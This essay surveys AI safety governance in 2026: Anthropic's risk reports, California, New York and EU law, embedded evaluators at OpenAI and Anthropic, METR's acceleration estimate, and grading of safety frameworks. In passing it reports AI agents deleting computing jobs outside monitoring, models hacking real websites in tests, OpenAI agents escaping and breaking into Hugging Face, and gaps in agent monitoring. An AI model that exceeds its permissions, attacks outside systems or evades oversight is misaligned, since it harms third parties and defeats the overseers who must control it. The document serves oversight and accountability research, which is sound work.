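Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, gives the same dates and figures, and adds Anthropic's reasoning that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks.

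As a result, Anthropic corrected its February risk rating for known biological and chemical weapons from very low to low. The February report had not considered the contractor platforms. The harm was probably small, but Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In August it also raised its risk rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but that was because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

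The gap also seems inconsistent with the policy then in force. Since October 2024, Anthropic had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, provided that it combined access controls with monitoring. This exception does not seem to have covered users Anthropic had not vetted, on platforms where the system discarded the warnings.

The other checks probably would not have caught it either. Staff can report only problems they know about, and a review of procedure could have found that Anthropic had followed every step in preparing the February report. There was no list of all the ways people could reach a model, and nobody to send a forbidden request through each one to see whether the classifiers blocked it.

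Anthropic has found other failures almost by accident. ai.rud.is reports that an AI agent working outside the company's monitoring deleted many computing jobs, and that staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three cases during tests, and that the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review past runs. US Representative Casar's office has pressed Anthropic to say whether there were other cases. Outside testing has also found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, and the company has since closed some of those gaps.

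Mowshowitz nevertheless thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading the report, assuming it had not left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to reveal them all. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such reports is not evidence that rivals have fewer gaps, and ranking companies by the number of failures they admit would penalize Anthropic for looking for its own.

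### What the law requires

Outsiders no longer depend entirely on what companies choose to disclose. California and the EU have laws in force that cover frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
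| What the company must publish | Its framework, and a summary of its risk assessments with each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

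SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the rules it writes for itself. The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, which partly makes up for those models having no system card. It must not make materially misleading statements about how well it complies. It must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and update its directors every quarter, which makes part of Anthropic's internal reporting system a legal requirement.

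As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It gives companies less time to report incidents and sets up an oversight office within New York's financial regulator.

In Europe, the binding law is the AI Act, and a company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office its framework and, normally before release, a report on each model that poses systemic risk, so the regulator sees much more than the public does. The possible fines are also much larger than under SB 53. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $3 million for three violations of SB 53.

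California's approach has a gap, because the document the law enforces need not be the one a company is known for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for their legal duties, so Anthropic could break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily violating SB 53. A company can also avoid a violation by loosening its legal framework first, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

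OpenAI has since asked California for stricter rules, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August. The request came a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had previously opposed the law, SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

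The Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirements. The framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a tier from one to three for each of the four risks it covers, including loss of control. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

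In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed all three under its Preparedness Framework instead.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the governance document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. On this view, the governance document adds no separate tests.

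This defence is fairly good for cyberattacks. The top cyber tier has the same definition as the Critical level, so anyone who reads that Astra is Critical can work out its tier. The defence is much weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as a separate category. Astra's system card contains many tests of whether the model would break rules or evade monitoring, so OpenAI clearly studied the danger. But OpenAI published no conclusion about which loss-of-control tier Astra had reached, so nobody outside the company can tell which safeguards its rules required.

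SB 53 also requires a company to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework. OpenAI should arguably have published any tier it assigned for loss of control. If it assigned none, it seems to have skipped a step it had promised to take. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their rules but must then follow them. Johnston seems to have the better argument on loss of control, though OpenAI disputes the allegation.

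Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In November 2026 the attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, but under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran dangerous tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. That month, four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair-competition law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If the attorney general's argument succeeds, a company could be liable for what it told the public about its safety precautions even if it had followed its framework exactly.

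## Reviews by outside evaluators with inside access

Outsiders who suspect that a frontier developer has misjudged a model usually have only the developer's own account to go on. In an external review, an outside body sees evidence the company has not published, such as internal test results or the full text of a risk assessment, and publishes its own judgment. In the most ambitious arrangements, assessors work inside the company for weeks or months with nearly the same access as an employee.

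Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because a model could do damage inside the company, some models recognise tests, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during development, so no test of a finished model could have prevented it. The argument is sound, though Apollo does this kind of work and has an interest in the conclusion.

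### What the two sides agree beforehand

An evaluator can review a document or investigate a question. When METR reviews a risk report, it checks whether the company's evidence supports the company's conclusion. Between August and October 2026, it took on the harder task of working out for itself how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Reviewing a document takes less time, but the document will probably omit any danger the company has overlooked. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered only the section on automated research, so METR had no chance of discovering that contractors were using the models with the biological weapons classifiers off.

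Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or falsify. This gives both sides something definite to argue about, but the developer could leave out the claims it would find hardest to defend, so the evaluator needs to help choose the claims.

The company controls access. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and OpenAI can decline requests from its assessors. The company can also remove confidential material from the published review. Every company insists on this, so it matters what the evaluator may say about the removals. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. Without the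 right to disclose this, an evaluator could not tell readers whether the cuts were trivial or had removed the review's best evidence.

METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from the companies, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The companies do give it free tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. METR also needs access from the companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR has acknowledged it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

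Personal conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. One member of the METR team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work.

Finally, the evaluator needs the right to publish a conclusion the company dislikes. OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they include time for the company to fix findings before publication. That delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but much less sense for a finding that the company has underestimated a risk, because it then mainly helps the company prepare its reply.

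### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what each will do.

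| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
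| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

The assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. This is far more access than an evaluator gets from a few days with a finished product. METR, for example, can check reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed.

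Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim is very important because clean logs are weak evidence about a model that, like Astra, can do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

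Apollo also accepted an unusual condition about interviews. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs were missing, it would need OpenAI's attestation, and could otherwise report only that OpenAI had declined to give one. The rule protects readers from rumour, but it can also make it harder to report failures that left no record, for which staff are often the best source.

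Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in more detail:

- Staff: OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Access: Transluce sees several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their raw written reasoning. It can ask for more, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
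- Money: OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce takes no fee.
- Disputes: Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- Publication: Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. It may not publish results about internal-only models.

The most restrictive of these terms is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Evaluators work inside a company largely to study what models do before release, and the public will learn least about this from Transluce. If Transluce finds that an internal model cheats and hides it, the board committee will receive the full findings, but Transluce can publish only its results on models already on sale. It can still say that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

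Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz is pleased that credible evaluators will do valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but he regards the terms as a retreat. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

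Goodfire's role is the least like an outside review. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. These ties don't make Goodfire's findings less useful to OpenAI's engineers, but the other three are better sources for an independent opinion of OpenAI.

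There is some evidence that inside access helps evaluators find problems. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified the patches. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another test of the monitoring, which would be a good time to check them.

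### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic began in 2025 with a trial report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company or its users, written partly as practice for obligations its policy might impose later. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It published an internal review of the report alongside one by METR.

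METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, along with other unpublished material, and how both organisations revised their texts during the process. This access allowed METR to comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. METR thought the exercise came much closer to the scrutiny it wanted for AI companies, but warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

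In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public text and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also drew on its own tests of the model, so it did not depend entirely on what Anthropic chose to show it. METR found the evidence generally clear.

METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. With only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed.

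Much of the trouble was with a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no, which can make a result look unanimous when someone didn't answer. In a small survey, one person's view can matter, and the employee who skips the question may be the one who is unsure.

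METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research before reaching that point, and METR thought this could contribute to the same danger. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer scales, and evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. That evidence gave outsiders good reason to be reassured in May, but Anthropic did not have it in February, when it had to decide whether its argument was strong enough.

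METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as METR first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections. It recommended that readers use the first. This was sensible, since a review that described only the corrected text would have left out the error METR had found.

Even so, METR checked only part of the case. In the updated version, METR noted that the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, none of which Anthropic had published in full. METR saw some of this material through other work with the company but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

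The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This matters because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and thought it should next time. METR did review the report's section on automated research.

### One exercise across four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, rather than starting from a company's own report. METR wanted to know how likely these agents were to start a rogue deployment, in which they would run without the company's knowledge or control. The companies gave METR access to non-public information and approved what it disclosed about them. METR wrote private reports as well as the public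 one. It said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Asking four companies the same question makes it harder for any one of them to define the problem in its own favour. But METR had to cover all four within a month, which limited the depth of its review. Its next major assessment took more than twice as long and covered one question at one company.

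### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

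METR's main conclusion, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most but not all of the team supported the conclusion.

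The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR plotted the scores against time and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In about a year, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken nearly two years at the old pace.

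METR knew when each unreleased model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place these models on the same timeline as the public ones. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress when the first Mythos model appeared, after which progress continued at its previous rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. METR said only that they made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more plausible.

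The confidence interval understates the estimate's uncertainty because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
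| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's range of unsurprising results, using all its evidence | about 1.3 to 3 |

METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later increase look larger. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on a growing number of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

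### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. This estimate was subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

The interviews help explain why AI's contribution to the speedup is hard to measure. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research can still be delayed by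 limited computing power or produce nothing useful, so staff could work 12 times faster while the company as a whole became only twice as fast.

METR reported that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life". It did not find that AI was improving itself without people.

The 80% figure matters for Anthropic's automated research threshold, which requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the new pace is only about 1.7 times that. To meet the threshold with the same AI share, the new pace would have to be about 2.7, which is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. So "about twice as fast" does not by itself put Anthropic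 over the threshold, and a small change in a subjective guess could change whether the threshold is met.

METR nevertheless found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have met the test for dramatic acceleration.

### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing details about bottlenecks are especially important because they would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

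Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Both reasons are credible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to any rival. But they apply most strongly to the most important evidence, so reviews like this will probably become harder to check as AI does more of the research.

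Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to combine it. But outside experts could have proposed better interpretations or shown that METR had relied too heavily on one.

Midway through the work, Anthropic also withdrew METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so its assessment provides no evidence about that division. Because METR disclosed the withdrawal, readers at least know not to assume that it looked and found nothing wrong.

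### How Anthropic came to say it had met the threshold

METR, which had access to the private version of the August Risk Report, found that its tone differed from that of the public version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

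Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its best estimate, but it was a poor summary because a reader would have imagined a comfortable margin where there was almost none. Only someone who can see both the statement and the estimate can find this kind of problem.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public Risk Report | Research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
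| August | Private version | Best estimate just under 2; plausibly above it |
| 9 November | Statement on Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had probably not crossed the automated research threshold |
| 10 November | Filing for investors | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models |

The last two statements are a day apart but don't quite contradict each other, because one concerns a model that existed and the other relies on models that Anthropic expected to have. A company that wants early warning should count a threshold as met when it expects to have models that meet it, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. But nobody outside the company can check that expectation. METR saw forecasts for a future model during its assessment, but forecasts were among the things it could not describe.

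METR's work, published five days before the filing, may have changed Anthropic's mind. But Anthropic had the same data all along and was learning more about its next models in the meantime. It was also about to sell shares to the public. Investors may welcome rapid progress, and a company preparing to list has a strong reason not to understate an important risk. A company writing a safety report has different motives, so a change in wording need not reflect a change in the evidence.

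### Trusting a verdict without the evidence

For a reader of the public version, METR's assessment is closer to expert testimony than to a scientific paper, because its value depends on whether METR is competent, honest and free to disagree. The record is fairly good on all three. METR told Anthropic in May that its evidence was inadequate, complained in November about the redactions, and pointed out that the August report could have been more informative. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the evaluators were not confirming what they already believed.

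Outsiders can examine the benchmark analysis more closely than any other part of METR's argument, but METR relied more on other parts. An outsider who finds a flaw in the estimate of 1.9 weakens the public argument but can't tell how much of the private argument still holds. Even if the benchmark analysis is convincing, it doesn't confirm METR's judgment about bottlenecks or the share of the speedup due to AI.

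A second group with the same access could reduce this dependence. If it reached similar estimates without consulting METR, readers would have much better reason to believe them, even with the same passages blacked out. Mowshowitz supports another remedy, the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full assessment and question the people who made the forecasts.

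## Grading the published texts from outside

Readers of METR's reviews have to trust evidence they cannot see. Anyone can check the grades given to a published framework against its text, but the text may not accurately reflect what the company does.

A grader lists what a good framework should contain, looks for each item in the document and turns the findings into a score. The score depends heavily on the list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, checked companies against a broad set of practices the British government had asked about, and gave Google DeepMind 75% for its safety policies before the company had published a framework. SaferAI, which graded only the framework, later gave Google DeepMind 20%.

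### SaferAI's percentages

Stelling and colleagues sorted their 65 criteria into four groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Each group counts for a quarter of the total. A framework scores from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion. A firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and then two more checked every score for consistency.

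The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score only 54%. Almost no company described a way to look for dangers that nobody had yet identified. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

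All these scores predate the 2026 rewrites. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The advice may well have been good, but the result also suggests that a company can raise its score by learning what the graders look for.

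### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. For the newest edition, published in July 2026, the institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent companies a survey. Expert reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. For frameworks, a B means a robust document with minor gaps, a D means a weak and vague one, and an F means no credible framework. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades.

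| Company | SaferAI study (2025) | Index, frameworks only, summer 2025 | Index, frameworks only, summer 2026 | Index, overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | Not graded | D- | D- |
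| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F | F |

Only the 2026 grades account for any of that year's rewrites. They cover Anthropic's version 3.2, from April, but not the current version 3.4. For OpenAI, the reviewers still had the April 2025 text.

Anthropic's framework grade from the Future of Life Institute rose from C to B-, even though the company had dropped its promise to pause in the meantime. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also credited Anthropic for its detailed threat models and its commitment to outside reviews. But the two grades are hard to compare because different people gave them. The institute used SaferAI's framework grades in summer 2025, according to its *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, and its own panel did the grading in 2026.

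The panel did not always follow the scale. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, which should mean an F, but reviewers raised their grades slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. That put them just below xAI, which has a framework with some numerical thresholds but does not specify who decides whether to release a model.

The overall grades need even more caution. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the Index still gives it a C+. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company filled in the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could fail both and still run its tests well, though neither indicator affects the grade for frameworks.

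The evidence the institute collected for its reviewers is more informative than the letter grades. It quotes successive versions of the same document, so readers can see how the promises changed. In 2024 Google wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development if its safeguards were not ready. By February 2025 it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so, and the latest two versions make no such commitment. In April 2026 Meta changed its instruction for models at the Critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with these weakened commitments and gave the grades afterwards.

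### Broader criteria and simpler checks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F and broken down into indicators, 21 in all, when only four companies had published a framework. The criteria cover whether a framework would work, whether the company is likely to follow it and whether outsiders can check. These are better questions than whether a document mentions a particular practice, but they are harder to answer consistently. Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion such as "robustness" does not specify what a company would have to do to satisfy it. The paper did not grade any company, so it has no results to compare with other gradings.

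Trackers of the Seoul commitments record only whether each signatory has published a framework, so Cohere does as well as Anthropic. METR compares what the frameworks contain but does not score them.

### What OpenAI's framework permits

Other researchers have asked what a company could do without violating its framework. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from the study of how people use objects. They judged whether each provision demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. A demand is the strongest because nobody can work around it.

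They concluded that the April 2025 framework requires nothing of OpenAI. By their reading, it requests tests for a small minority of AI risks, encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

The claim about demands is true but not very informative, because it rests partly on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and every voluntary framework would fail by that standard. The count of risks is a little unfair, because Coggins and colleagues used a list of 24 categories that includes discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which readers wouldn't expect to find in a document about catastrophes. The finding about Medium models goes beyond the text, since OpenAI had deleted that level from its scheme. Still, the framework requires no extra safeguards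 for a model below High.

The finding about the chief executive is much stronger. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides its resources and can reject its advice. The same person can also act without consulting the group. OpenAI's stated reason is that the group should not be able to "filibuster", meaning to block a decision by delaying it. This power would make sense in an emergency that required a quick shutdown, but the framework does not limit it to emergencies. A board committee can reverse the decision, but the model may already be in use by then. The Future of Life Institute's main recommendation to OpenAI in 2026 was to remove the power to override the group.

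### Scoring one criterion: how much risk is acceptable?

Stelling and colleagues want each company to state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. An ideal answer, with numbers invented for illustration, might read, "We will not release a model if we estimate that it adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over 1,000 people." All twelve companies scored below 25% on this part of the study.

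For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's current policy calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing a model. This wording earns some credit for covering likelihood, severity and the people involved, but neither "significantly" nor Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe includes a number, and the standard is only a recommendation. A score of 25% on SaferAI's scale, given when a company has partly addressed a criterion, seems about right.

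Version 3.1 of Google's framework defines neither "severe" harm nor harm that is "significant but not severe". Google deserves a little credit for requiring the "appropriate governance function" to judge the remaining risk "acceptable" before it releases a model. But the framework does not specify which person or committee makes that judgment, or limit the risk they may accept. A score of 10%, which SaferAI gives when a company barely acknowledges the point, seems fair.

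Another grader could reasonably give Anthropic a higher score, especially if they counted its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for its legal duties. That document describes large-scale harm with figures like those in California's law, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident. These figures make severity measurable, but they don't limit risk, because Anthropic gives no number for how high a probability of such an incident is too high. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing one and a model with a 1 in 10 million chance both pose a risk of the same defined harm.

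SaferAI graded only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it considered the more comprehensive of the two documents, while the Index's reviewers saw evidence from both. A company with several frameworks can therefore get different scores depending on which ones the grader reads.

### Do the graders agree?

SaferAI and the Index rank the five companies whose frameworks they both graded in nearly the same order. Both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They differ only on Meta and Google, which SaferAI separated by a single percentage point. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected. If those indicators omit something important, the Index probably omits it too.

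Graders disagree more when they use different criteria. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework described threats in more detail and made firmer commitments to monitoring after release. SaferAI gave Google no credit for its safety research or model reports. Both results can be right, because SaferAI was grading the companies' frameworks rather than their wider safety practices.

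Small changes in weighting can also change the order. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic beat OpenAI by one point because it led in governance, 49% to 35%. Governance counted for a quarter of the total, and without it OpenAI would have led by about 33% to 29%. The texts don't determine how much weight governance should get, if any.

It is harder to tell how much graders within one scheme disagree. SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few differences remained, and the institute publishes averages but keeps individual grades confidential. SaferAI does publish its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

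### Does a good text go with good conduct?

Anthropic had the highest score in SaferAI's study while its contractors were using models with the biological weapons classifiers off. The Index's reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade for frameworks two months before the company disclosed the failure, which neither they nor SaferAI could have found by reading the policy.

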